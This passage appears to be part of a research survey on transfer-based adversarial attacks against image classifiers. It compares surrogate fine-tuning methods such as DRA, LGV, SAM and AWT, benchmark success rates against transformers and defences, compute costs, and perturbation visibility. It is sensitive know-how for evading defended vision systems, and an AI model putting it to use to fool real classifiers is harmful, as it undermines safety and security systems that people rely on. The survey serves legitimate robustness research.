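Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured σ and similarity to ordinary targets on ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-50s fine-tuned on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As r increased from zero, σ dropped steeply and then levelled off, while similarity declined gradually throughout. They argue that transfer improves while the surrogate is quickly becoming smoother, and worsens once its smoothness levels off and similarity keeps falling.

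This account is compatible with the one about shared features, since a surrogate that ignores some of the target's features should also have a different gradient. Zhang, Hu and colleagues support this account with a lower bound on the probability of transfer that rises with similarity and falls with σ. The bound uses the lowest similarity on any image, so it is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting success rates.

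They attribute the falling similarity to adversarial training images that lie outside the range of natural images, so the surrogate and target learn from different data. Their indirect evidence comes from networks trained with four kinds of data augmentation. The three that change the labels reduced similarity the most, while Cutout, which blanks out part of an image and keeps its label, reduced it only slightly. This shows that altered training data can reduce similarity, but not that unnatural images cause the drop in adversarial training.

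### Matching the gradient to the data

IAA, described earlier, adjusts two settings of a trained network so that its attack direction leads away from real data. The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA), from *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), has a similar aim but fine-tunes the network's weights. It trains on labelled images to minimise the classification loss plus a weighted second loss, which measures how far the network's gradient is from the gradient of the data distribution. DRA then runs an ordinary PGD attack on the fine-tuned network.

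Let s(x) = −∇ₓL(f(x), y), which is the direction in which the surrogate becomes more confident of the correct label, and let p(x) be the density of real images with that label. The second loss should make s match ∇log p, so it starts from

E‖s(x) − ∇log p(x)‖²,

where E is the average over real images. Expanding the square gives three terms. The term with ∇log p alone does not depend on the network's weights, so training can ignore it. The cross term contains the unknown density, but the integration by parts used for IAA removes it. What remains is

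E[‖s(x)‖² + 2 · div s(x)],

which needs only real images and the network's own derivatives. This is the standard score-matching loss.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution, so ∇log p(x) = −x. If the surrogate's gradient is s(x) = −cx, the loss is c² − 2c, which is lowest at c = 1, where the two gradients match. An attack moves the input against s, which pushes it away from zero, the point where the data are most common.

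DRA does more than smooth the surrogate, because a surrogate with a completely flat loss has c = 0 and scores 0, while the best one scores −1. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes DRA as a smoothing method. The ‖s‖² term does penalise steep slopes at real images, which probably makes the surrogate somewhat robust.

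In TA-Bench, fine-tuning the surrogate with DRA worked about as well as making it slightly robust through adversarial training. With I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues found that DRA lowered the targets' average accuracy from 87.79% to 48.55%, and adversarial training lowered it to 47.49%. An attacker can therefore get a gain of this size without trying to match the data distribution.

### Using a flat region of weight space

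A network is flat in weight space if its training loss stays low when its weights change a little. The flat maxima used in PGN concern changes to the image instead. Weight-space flatness might help transfer because a target trained on the same data resembles a copy of the surrogate with different weights. An image that fools many nearby versions of the surrogate should depend less on the details of any one version. The comparison is only approximate when the target has a different architecture.

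LGV (large geometric vicinity), from 2022, collects multiple versions of the surrogate by continuing to train it with a high learning rate and saving the weights along the way. The high rate keeps the weights from settling at one point. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and loss w²/2, and each training step subtracts η(w + ε) from w, where η is the learning rate and ε is random noise with variance 1. In the long run, w varies around zero with variance η/(2 − η). This is 0.005 for η = 0.01 and 0.33 for η = 0.5, so the weight covers a much wider region at the higher rate.

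The attack uses the saved networks one after another in random order, so each step needs only one gradient evaluation, as with Ghost Networks. The saved networks come from further training rather than from random changes to a network's layers, so they should make sensible predictions.

Bayesian fine-tuning, published in 2023 by Li and colleagues, who also built TA-Bench, treats the weights as uncertain. A single fine-tuning run produces an approximate posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights which fit the training data. The attack draws M sets of weights θ₁ to θ_M from it and looks for the image x′ within the budget that maximises

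(1/M) · Σₖ L(f_θₖ(x′), y).

With I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, LGV lowered the average accuracy of TA-Bench's target models to 74.84%, and Bayesian fine-tuning lowered it to 63.40%. DRA and adversarial training lowered it clearly more, though the ranking of these methods changes with a stronger back-end attack.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seeks flatness with just one network. It chooses weights that minimise the worst training loss within a distance ρ of them:

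min over θ, max over ‖θ′ − θ‖₂ ≤ ρ, of the training loss at θ′.

Each training step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and found that, for every other training method they tested, a SAM network's gradients were closer to those of networks trained that way than an ordinary network's gradients were. Weights in a flat region of the loss may therefore help transfer by increasing gradient similarity.

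Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that collecting several networks around a surrogate, as LGV does, can weaken the attack if the surrogate has already been improved.

### Learning from another network

The Dark Surrogate Model (DSM) trains a new surrogate to imitate an already trained network, the teacher. As *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), a paper on radar-image classifiers, describes it, the new surrogate learns from the teacher's "soft output", meaning its probabilities for all the classes. The usual loss for this kind of training is

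−Σₖ qₖ · log pₖ,

where qₖ is the teacher's probability for class k and pₖ is the new surrogate's.

An ordinary label might be "tabby cat". A teacher model might instead assign 80% to tabby cat, 15% to lynx and 5% to fox, so the new surrogate also learns what else the image resembles. DSM gets more of this information by training on images altered with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, giving the teacher at least two objects to classify.

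The use of CutMix is surprising, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that it makes attacks from a surrogate much less successful. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, average success against four targets was 81.1% with ordinary training, 48.1% when they applied CutMix with a probability of 10%, and 19.1% when they raised that probability to 90%. Label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small equal probability, also lowered success, to 50.4% at its mildest setting.

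DSM may work anyway because its labels come from a teacher. CutMix normally sets the label by the area of each pasted image, and label smoothing treats all wrong classes alike. A teacher's probabilities depend on what is visible in the image, and training on them should keep the new surrogate close to a normally trained network. A direct test would compare DSM with and without the teacher's labels on the same CutMix images.

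Model Alignment fine-tunes an existing surrogate to minimize a loss that measures how much its predictions differ from those of a witness model, a second, independently trained network. If the surrogate's prediction depends on a feature that the witness does not use, the two will tend to disagree, so training should reduce that feature's influence.

This loss compares predictions, so it does not guarantee that the two networks' gradients, which the attack uses, will match. Two networks can give the same probabilities for an image and still respond differently to a small change in it. Agreement on many varied images makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Model Alignment also requires the attacker to have a second network, which gives it an advantage in comparisons with methods that use only one.

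### Adjusting the weights during the attack

Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT), by Chen and colleagues, needs no training data. It tunes the surrogate on the image under attack, using the loss

L(f_θ(xₜ), y) + L(f_θ(x), y),

where xₜ is the current adversarial image and x the original. At each step of the attack, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and move the weights a little way uphill.
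2. Compute the weight gradient again at that point.
3. Go back to the previous weights and move them downhill along the second gradient.
4. Update the image with PGN, using the adjusted surrogate.

It restores the original weights after the last step. The first three operations are a SAM update, which lowers the loss that the attack is designed to raise. The surrogate therefore learns to resist the current perturbation, and the attack has to find one that still works. This is in effect a very short run of adversarial training. The second term of the loss keeps the surrogate accurate on the original image.

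Chen and colleagues used ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average success rate against nine vision transformers rose from 52.9% for PGN to 61.7% for AWT. With a ResNet-101 surrogate, it rose from 64.9% to 69.5%. The gains against convolutional networks were smaller, and on Inception v4, success with the ResNet-101 surrogate rose only from 82.1% to 82.4%.

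They also added the weight tuning to attacks that do not use PGN. Over nine targets, it raised average success by 4.8 points for DIM and 15.8 points for SIM, so it can help without PGN's sampling. Each step needs two extra backward passes to compute the weight gradients.

The theory behind AWT is weaker than these results. Chen and colleagues argue that a small change to the input can reproduce the effect of a small change to the weights, so an image in a flat region should transfer to networks with different weights. Their proof shows only that the two changes can produce similar outputs. Leaving the input unchanged would also give a similar output, because a tiny change to the weights hardly affects it. The argument also starts with targets that share the surrogate's architecture.

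### Scores on the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues include all of these methods except slightly robust surrogates and surrogates trained with SAM. The third column below averages results over the four vision transformers and five defences, which none of the attacks used as surrogates.

| Attack | Average success | Average over the nine | Success against ViT | Success against the adversarially trained network | Success against DiffPure |
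|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 27.7% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| DSM | 58.3% | 45.7% | 28.4% | 45.0% | 20.4% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.4% | 28.0% | 44.6% | 18.0% |
| Model Alignment | 66.1% | 54.6% | 38.4% | 44.1% | 23.0% |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 74.1% | 63.0% | 53.7% | 48.6% | 24.8% |
| AWT | 74.4% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 50.5% | 49.2% |
| DRA | 86.4% | 82.2% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

The benchmark lists LGV and Bayesian fine-tuning among attacks that use four base networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. LGV almost certainly used fewer, because it fooled Inception v3 only 80.6% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary four-network ensemble.

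It is less clear whether Bayesian fine-tuning used one base network or four. It fooled each of the four networks at least 96.5% of the time, which would be unsurprising in either case. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe it as sampling from the posterior of "the surrogate model" after a single fine-tuning run, which suggests one. Either way, its average over the other nine targets is a fairer measure than its overall average. On those nine, it beats the ordinary four-network ensemble by 63.0% to 52.2%, so the number of base networks cannot account for its whole lead over momentum.

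AWT runs PGN internally, so its score is best compared with PGN's. PGN alone averages 70.6%, and tuning the weights adds 3.8 points. AWT's large lead over LGV and Model Alignment therefore comes more from PGN's sampling than from the tuning.

DRA transfers far better than the other methods, especially against defences. It defeats randomised smoothing 85.7% of the time, compared with 27.4% for momentum and 44.9% for AWT. This would make sense if DRA's fine-tuning makes the surrogate fairly robust, since Springer and colleagues found that attacks from robust surrogates transfer much better to robust targets. The table doesn't include a slightly robust ResNet-50, so it is unclear how much of DRA's lead simple adversarial training could match.

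Other kinds of retraining helped much less. MTA, which trains a surrogate so that attacks on it fool a set of existing networks, averaged 47.0%. AGS, which uses contrastive learning, averaged 54.1%, and QAA, which simulates low-precision arithmetic in the surrogate, averaged 46.8%.

### Smoother loss, similar gradients or flatter weights

Zhang, Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence for comparing the three explanations, because they trained the same architectures in many ways and attacked them all with PGD. The table shows average attack success against four targets on each dataset. Every regularised network whose smoothness they measured kept an accuracy above 90%, so poor predictions should not explain the differences.

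| Training | What it tries to reduce | CIFAR-10 at 4/255 | ImageNette at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the training loss | 55.2% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial | the worst loss near each image | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Input gradient regularisation (IR) | the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels | 59.5% | 67.9% |
| Input Jacobian regularisation (JR) | the slopes of the class scores with respect to the pixels | 74.2% | 69.8% |
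| Explicit gradient regularisation (ER) | the slope of the loss with respect to the weights | 58.6% | 31.4% |
| SAM | the worst loss near the weights | 75.9% | 52.1% |
| SAM with IR | both | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| SAM with JR | both | 81.0% | 77.3% |

A smoother loss helps transfer but cannot fully explain it. On CIFAR-10, IR and JR both produced much smoother networks than SAM, yet SAM had the highest success of the three. Label smoothing made networks smoother but reduced transfer on both datasets.

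A loss that is flat around the weights is not enough for good transfer either. ER seeks flatness much as SAM does but improves transfer far less. On ImageNette, SAM also falls behind IR, JR and adversarial training. The ranking may differ from that on CIFAR-10 because the CIFAR-10 surrogates were trained from scratch, while the ImageNette surrogates started from trained ImageNet classifiers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that flatness in weight space and smoothness in the input are closely linked. Across images, they found a correlation of 0.93 between the sizes of the loss gradients with respect to the weights and to the pixels. But both gradients contain the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is large when the network classifies an image with low confidence. Hard images will therefore tend to have large gradients of both kinds in any network. When Zhang, Hu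 and colleagues trained networks for flat weights, input smoothness improved only slightly and unstably.

Gradient similarity explains why SAM can beat smoother networks and why strong adversarial training eventually hurts. It does not explain why mild adversarial training helps, since that lowers similarity from the start. The results best fit the view that a surrogate needs both a smooth loss and gradients that still resemble those of ordinary networks, and that SAM mainly helps preserve this resemblance. Combining SAM with other methods supports this view: SAM with JR has the highest average on CIFAR-10, and SAM with IR has the highest on ImageNette.

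An attacker can measure smoothness on the surrogate, but gradient similarity depends on a target they cannot inspect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore compared gradients among their own networks, trained in different ways, and then combined a method that gave high similarity with one that gave high smoothness.

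## What each kind costs

An attacker pays for computation once to prepare the surrogate and again for every image. Counted in gradient evaluations, the total is

C = F + N · T · k,

where F is the one-off cost of preparing the surrogate, N is the number of images, T is the number of steps and k is the number of gradient evaluations per step. A ten-step momentum attack on 1,000 images has F = 0 and k = 1, so it costs 1,000 × 10 × 1 = 10,000 evaluations.

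| Method | Kind | F | k | Total for 1,000 images, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, DIM | model-agnostic | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| SGM, BPA | model-modifying | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| MUP | model-modifying | 0 | 2 | 20,000 |
| SIM | model-agnostic | 0 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Admix | model-agnostic | 0 | 15 | 150,000 |
| Variance tuning | model-agnostic | 0 | 21 | 210,000 |
| PGN | model-agnostic | 0 | 40 | 400,000 |
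| AWT | model-modifying | 0 | about 44 | 440,000 |
| PAS | model-modifying | 0.2 to 0.5 million | 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 million |
| Surrogate fine-tuned for ten epochs | model-modifying | 12.8 million | 1 | 12.8 million |

Changing the model can take the least compute or the most. SGM takes the same compute as plain momentum. AWT takes more per image than PGN because it adds two weight gradients per step, each covering both the adversarial image and the original. PAS runs 2,000 search trials on 256 images, which makes 512,000 evaluations, although its published run time corresponds to about 200,000.

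An ensemble multiplies k by the number of surrogates the attack uses at each step. The Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), from *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reduces this computation by drawing a few networks at random from a larger pool at each step. With momentum, attacking all 20 networks at every step succeeded 93.2% of the time on average over eight targets. Drawing four at each step succeeded 88.4% of the time with a fifth of the computation, while using the same four throughout succeeded 72.6% of the time.

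### When fine-tuning pays for itself

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so ten epochs of fine-tuning cost about 12.8 million evaluations. Suppose the alternative is an attack that averages 20 gradients per step for ten steps. It costs 200 evaluations per image, while a k = 1 attack on the fine-tuned surrogate costs 10. The saving is 190 evaluations per image, so if both attacks succeed equally often, the training pays for itself after

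12,800,000 / 190 ≈ 67,400 images.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Training cost | Saving per image | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.8 million | 190 | 67,400 images |
| One epoch of fine-tuning | 1.28 million | 190 | 6,700 |
| The alternative uses k = 40, like PGN | 12.8 million | 390 | 32,800 |
| The alternative uses k = 5, like SIM | 12.8 million | 40 | 320,000 |
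| Both attacks run for 100 steps | 12.8 million | 1,900 | 6,700 |
| Adversarial training with three attack steps per training image | 51.2 million | 190 | 269,500 |
| 100 attackers share the surrogate and its cost | 128,000 each | 190 | 670 each |

The estimate of training compute is probably too low, because a training step also has to compute the gradient for every weight, which an attack on the pixels can skip. As a rule of thumb, a training evaluation takes about one and a half times as much compute as an attack evaluation, which would move the first break-even point to about 101,000 images.

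Most experiments use far fewer images than this. At the 2026 benchmark's scale of 1,000 images and ten steps, the averaged attack takes 200,000 evaluations, one sixty-fourth as many as fine-tuning. The gap is much smaller at TA-Bench's scale of 5,000 images and 100 steps, where the averaged attack takes 10 million evaluations and fine-tuning followed by a k = 1 attack takes 13.3 million.

Sharing fine-tuned models changes the calculation most. Li and colleagues downloaded all the fine-tuned ResNet-50s they tested for TA-Bench from the code repositories of the papers that proposed them. For anyone who does the same, F is zero and the fine-tuned surrogate saves computation from the first image. An attacker who needs a different architecture or different training data still has to do all the training, and Li and colleagues left fine-tuning more advanced architectures to future work.

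If success rates differ, the attacker can compare the computation per successful image. Suppose the averaged attack succeeds 70% of the time and the attack on the fine-tuned surrogate 50%. Each success takes 200 / 0.7 ≈ 286 evaluations with the first, and 10 / 0.5 = 20 plus a share of the training with the second. The break-even point rises to about 48,200 successes, or 96,300 images attacked with the fine-tuned surrogate. This comparison only makes sense for an attacker who doesn't care which images succeed. Someone who has to get one particular image past a classifier would usually prefer the higher success rate.

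TA-Bench also includes a case in which an unchanged surrogate competes without the large k that the example assumes it needs. With a budget of 16/255, I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 reduced the targets' accuracy to 13.43% when the surrogate was fine-tuned with DRA and 15.18% when it was fine-tuned with adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the benchmark's best combination of augmentations and momentum reduced it to 15.30%, also with one gradient evaluation per step. When success and computation per image are both about equal, attacking more images never makes up for the computation spent on fine-tuning.

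### What the formula leaves out

The methods also differ in how much memory they need. Computing 20 gradients one after another takes little more memory than computing one, but computing them all at once takes much more. Ensembles have to hold several networks in memory. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, peak GPU memory was 7.3 GB for four ResNets and 21.9 GB for four dual-path networks, a larger convolutional design.

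Some attacks also require computation outside the surrogate. For example, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes a compressed code that part of an image generator turns back into a picture, rather than changing pixels directly. Every gradient has to pass through that part of the generator as well as the surrogate, so k understates the computation required.

Fine-tuning needs training data as well as computation. Chen and colleagues point out that most fine-tuning methods assume the attacker has extra data distributed like the target's training data. Such data is easy to get for ImageNet but may be impossible to get for a private system. AWT needs no training data, but its best weights differ from image to image, so an attacker who processes many images together has to either share one set of weights among them or keep a separate copy for each.

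The formula also omits the work of adapting changes in the forward or backward pass to each architecture. Choosing the wrong layer or missing an activation may weaken the attack without producing an error message. This work is hard to measure in gradient evaluations, and for an attacker with a few hundred images it may be the largest part of the effort.

Model-modifying methods also need a search for good settings. Li and colleagues tuned each method on 500 images separate from the test images. With 100 steps and k = 1, testing one setting takes 50,000 evaluations, and testing all 12 layers of a ViT takes 600,000. The attacker may have to repeat the search whenever the back-end attack changes. For NAA on ViT-B, the best layer was the fourth with I-FGSM and the tenth with the stronger back-end. Model-agnostic methods have settings too, but Li and colleagues ran most of these methods with default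 settings.

### The equal-cost test of VT, IR and TAIG

A method with a large k can perform well simply because it averages more gradients. Li and colleagues compared variance tuning (VT), interaction reduction (IR) and TAIG each with a baseline that used the same kind of augmentation and the same number of backward passes per step (20 for VT). Their results suggest that averaging more gradients explains most of the three methods' success.

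| Method | Proposed source of the gain | What the baseline does |
|---|---|---|
| VT | correcting the gradient with its neighbours' gradients | adds random noise to the image and averages the gradients |
| IR | making the effects of different parts of the perturbation less dependent on each other | removes random patches of the perturbation and averages the gradients |
| TAIG | using integrated gradients | scales the image, adds random noise and averages the gradients |

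All three baselines produced stronger attacks than the methods they imitated, on average over the surrogates. The result was the same when Li and colleagues limited the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

This is unsurprising for VT, because its correction brings the gradient close to the average over the neighbours. The baseline computes that average directly, using samples around the current image instead of the previous one.

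VT and its baseline were not quite exactly matched, because TA-Bench's noise changes each pixel by at most ε, while VT's original setting allows 1.5ε. The smaller range could explain part of the baseline's lead, and a test with equal ranges would show whether it does.

VT is still a useful attack, but it uses 21 times as many gradients as plain momentum, so its lead is not evidence that its particular correction helps. A paper that proposes a new mechanism needs a baseline that removes only that mechanism and uses the same number of gradients. For example, OPS's large lead over SIA in the 2026 benchmark disappeared when both attacks used ten copies.

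The baseline also has to benefit from the extra computation. Running I-FGSM for 20 times as many steps would match VT's computation, but it would be a weak baseline because extra steps can make I-FGSM's adversarial examples transfer worse.

The same problem arises with ensembles. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NAMEA, which attacks convolutional networks and transformers together. At each step, NAMEA computes one series of gradients on the image and another on a copy in which noise hides the regions that the surrogates rely on most. Finding those regions takes extra backward computation. With I-FGSM, NAMEA's average success rate against nine transformers was 46.7%, compared with 20.3% for a plain ensemble, which needs only one gradient per surrogate at each step. The comparison with SMER, at 32.6%, is more informative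 because SMER also runs several updates within each step.

### Measured run times

Yang, Zhang and colleagues provide some of the most useful measurements because they report both the time and memory needed to make 1,000 adversarial images. A momentum attack with ten steps and four surrogates per step took 1.8 minutes with ResNets and 6.4 minutes with dual-path networks. Both runs used 40,000 gradient evaluations, so comparing attacks by their number of evaluations is fair only when they use the same surrogate.

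At the ResNet rate of about 370 evaluations per second, the averaged attack in the break-even example would take nine minutes for 1,000 images, and ten epochs of fine-tuning would take nearly ten hours. These are rough estimates, since training and attacking use the hardware differently.

How an attack combines its surrogates can matter more than how many it uses. The attacks below all used momentum and four surrogates at a time, but SEA drew its four from a pool of 20 at each step.

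| Ensemble method | Average success | Minutes for 1,000 images | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 88.4% | 5.9 | 14.1 GB |
| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 | 20.1 GB |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 | 15.5 GB |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 | 19.1 GB |
| SMER | 80.4% | 92.9 | 21.9 GB |

SEA's larger pool explains much of its lead in success but not its lead in speed. SEA took 5.9 minutes with either plain momentum or TIM's gradient blur, which confirms that the blur adds almost no running time.

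Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the computation required as proportional to the number of networks used per step. Their measurements fit this only in the longer runs. In a 100-step targeted attack, going from three networks to two cut the time by about a third, from 37.9 minutes to 25.7. In ten-step runs, going from four networks to two cut the time from 5.9 minutes to 4.2, well short of half. Fixed overheads probably take up a larger share of a short run.

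Liu, Guo and Gao measured how much time their bilevel optimisation adds to a basic attack. As they added optimisation steps, the average run time rose 48%, from 1.96 to 2.91 seconds. They consider this acceptable because the success rate over ten targets rose from about 21% to 35%.

Generators instead have a large F and need little computation per image. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports training times on one RTX 4090 graphics card of about 4 hours for the basic version of its generator and about 25 hours for the most demanding version. Once trained, the generator makes an image in about the time an iterative attack takes, or less, but the paper doesn't report the time per image, so the break-even point is unknown.

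Many comparisons omit run times. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that many recent attacks gain transferability by using more computation, and they ask that future papers report the overhead, but their own result tables list only success rates. Li and colleagues name their hardware, an NVIDIA V100, but not how long each attack ran, and they downloaded surrogates that were already trained. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AWT uses more computation to achieve its success rates, but they do not list run times alongside them. Readers can often work out k from an attack's formula, but the computation needed for fine-tuning is harder to work out because it depends on the number of epochs, the training method and the hardware.

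## How the two kinds compare when used alone

In the 2026 benchmark, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the model-agnostic attack OPS has the highest average and the model-modifying attack DRA has the second highest. The table compares three leading attacks of each kind, with momentum alone (MI-FGSM) for reference. Among the model-agnostic attacks, MEF searches for flat maxima, and L2T and OPS transform the input. Among the model-modifying attacks, BPA changes the backward pass, AWT adjusts the weights during the attack, and DRA fine-tunes them beforehand.

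| Attack | Kind | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | model-agnostic | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| MEF | model-agnostic | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 75.7% |
| L2T | model-agnostic | 93.3% | 79.6% | 59.2% | 74.5% |
| OPS | model-agnostic | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| BPA | model-modifying | 92.1% | 58.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
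| AWT | model-modifying | 89.5% | 74.5% | 60.5% | 72.4% |
| DRA | model-modifying | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 85.8% |

These averages exclude the ResNet-50 surrogate, because fooling it is not transfer. Excluding it lowers the average for OPS from 91.2% to 90.4%, for DRA from 86.4% to 85.8%, and for momentum from 38.3% to 33.1%. The drop is largest for weak attacks because almost every attack fools its own surrogate.

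These attacks are not strictly used alone, since L2T, OPS and BPA all run on top of momentum and AWT includes PGN. LLTA, another model-related attack, averages slightly higher than BPA (68.7% versus 66.5%, with the surrogate included), but it also resizes the input, so it belongs to both kinds.

### The order depends on the target

OPS beats DRA by 2 points on ordinary convolutional networks and by 13 on transformers. Their averages across the five defences are almost equal. DRA is ahead on the adversarially trained network (70.8% to 60.9%) and on randomised smoothing (85.7% to 69.4%), while OPS is ahead on the three defences that clean the image first, including DiffPure (88.9% to 75.3%).

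DRA's two wins fit the idea that its fine-tuned surrogate is fairly robust. OPS computes its gradients on noisy, transformed copies, which may favour perturbations that still work after the input is cleaned.

The raw figures probably understate DRA's lead on the adversarially trained network, because the network seems to misclassify many of the images even without an attack. If it misclassified 39% of them before the attacks and still did afterwards, DRA fooled it on about 52% of the remaining images and OPS on about 36%.

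DRA's 10-point lead over MEF also comes mostly from results against the defences, since the two are almost level on transformers. Among the model-modifying attacks, BPA does slightly better than AWT on convolutional networks but much worse on transformers, so a paper that tested only convolutional targets would reverse their ranking.

TA-Bench shows a similar dependence on the target. Li and colleagues attacked from an ordinary ResNet-50 with their best combination of augmentations and momentum, and from a DRA-tuned ResNet-50 with plain I-FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, the model-agnostic combination was clearly stronger against ordinary targets, leaving them at 35.70% accuracy compared with 48.55% for DRA. Against three adversarially trained networks, DRA was slightly stronger, leaving them at 91.35% accuracy compared with 94.17% for the combination.

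Those last two figures also show that both attacks achieved little against well-defended classifiers. DRA's 70.8% in the 2026 benchmark should not be taken as typical of adversarial training, because it comes from a single adversarially trained network, was obtained with twice the budget, and includes images the network already misclassified.

### Smaller budgets and targeted attacks

Wang, Ge and colleagues advise against comparing attacks from different classes directly, because the methods are not mutually exclusive. They find it more useful to compare attacks within a class and then see which ones work well together. The attacks in the table also use very different amounts of computation.

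The budget of 16/255 also makes the six leading attacks hard to compare, because they all fool the three convolutional networks about 90% of the time or more. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, robust targets and smaller budgets.

The ranking changes for targeted attacks. In the 2026 benchmark's targeted tests, which use 300 steps, L2T got the four transformers to give the chosen label 73.7% of the time on average. OPS succeeded only 23.2% of the time, although it was well ahead of L2T in the untargeted tests. Bayesian fine-tuning, a model-modifying method, reached 40.7%. The benchmark has no targeted results for MEF, BPA, AWT or DRA.

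The OPS results against defences in that test look wrong. The benchmark reports a targeted success rate of 45.2% for OPS against the adversarially trained network, where no other targeted attack exceeds 0.3%. Weak untargeted attacks make this network misclassify at a rate close to 45.2%, so the OPS figure may include any wrong label as a success.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested three leading attacks under stricter protocols in July 2026. They used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate model and attacked 500 correctly classified images. The averages below cover three ordinary targets: the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B.

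| Attack | Kind | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | model-agnostic | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | model-agnostic | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | model-agnostic | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| AWT | model-modifying | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |

OPS performs best in every test, but at 4/255 it fails on about six images in seven. AWT and MEF are within a point of each other in both untargeted tests, and each leads in one, so that comparison gives no reason to prefer either kind. The tests did not include DRA, the strongest competitor to OPS.

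The lower rates at 4/255 fit Wang, Zheng and colleagues' warning about image damage, but a smaller budget makes any attack harder, so the drop alone can't show how much of the success at 16/255 came from damage. A large budget alone is not enough, because PGD also had 16/255 and succeeded only 6.2% of the time. A more direct test would add the perturbation made for one photograph to a different photograph. If that fooled the target models nearly as often, general damage would be the better explanation.

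The targeted column also requires some caution. AWT produced the chosen label on its own surrogate only 13.6% of the time, so its 0.0% on other models reflects a failed attack as much as poor transfer. The paper's settings list ten steps for attacks on classifiers, while the 2026 benchmark used 300 in its targeted tests, and more steps might have helped.

Changing the perturbation budget doesn't always change how the methods rank. Li and colleagues repeated their main tests with a budget of 16/255 instead of 8/255 and reached almost the same conclusions. The main exception was that DRA overtook adversarial training as the best way to prepare the surrogate for plain I-FGSM.

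### Comparing attacks at equal visibility

Two attacks with the same ε can differ in how visible their perturbations are, because one may push most pixels to the limit while the other pushes only a few that far. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*.

They first measured image quality at the usual 16/255, again with a ResNet-50 surrogate. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look. FID compares the features of a whole set of adversarial images with those of clean ones. Lower values of both mean a less visible change. The success rates cover eight networks, including the surrogate.

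| Attack | Average success | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 59.9 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 0.296 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.262 | 97.5 |
| A variant of MEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 143.2 |

Measured by FID, image quality falls with every gain in attack success. This pattern does not hold for LPIPS, where the MEF variant is nearly twice as successful as momentum and also less visible. FID may exaggerate the trade-off because it relies on the features of an Inception network, which a strong transfer attack is likely to disturb whether or not a person would notice the change.

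PGD's images look best at this budget, but the attack fails most of the time. The comparison is more informative when each attack uses the budget it needs to reach the same success rate. For example, if attack A needed a budget of 16 levels to fool 30% of targets and attack B needed only 5, someone who wanted a 30% success rate would choose B, even if B's images looked worse than A's when both used 16.

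Dai and colleagues found that the stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% success rate at much smaller budgets, and that at those budgets their images scored better than PGD's on the quality measures. Strong attacks therefore don't succeed just by making a more visible change. This also makes it less likely that OPS leads because of image damage, although damage may still add to its success at a budget of 16/255.

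They also proposed a wrapper, ST, that discourages an attack from pushing pixels to the limit. ST changes only the attack's update, not its gradients, so it is model-agnostic. Adding ST to momentum at a budget of 16/255 reduced LPIPS by 31% and raised the success rate slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Attacks with the same budget and nearly the same success rate can therefore produce perturbations that differ considerably in visibility.

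All seven attacks that Dai and colleagues wrapped leave the surrogate unchanged, so their results don't show how visible the perturbations from BPA, AWT or DRA would be at equal success. The quality scores also can't replace asking people what they can see.

### Choosing a different surrogate

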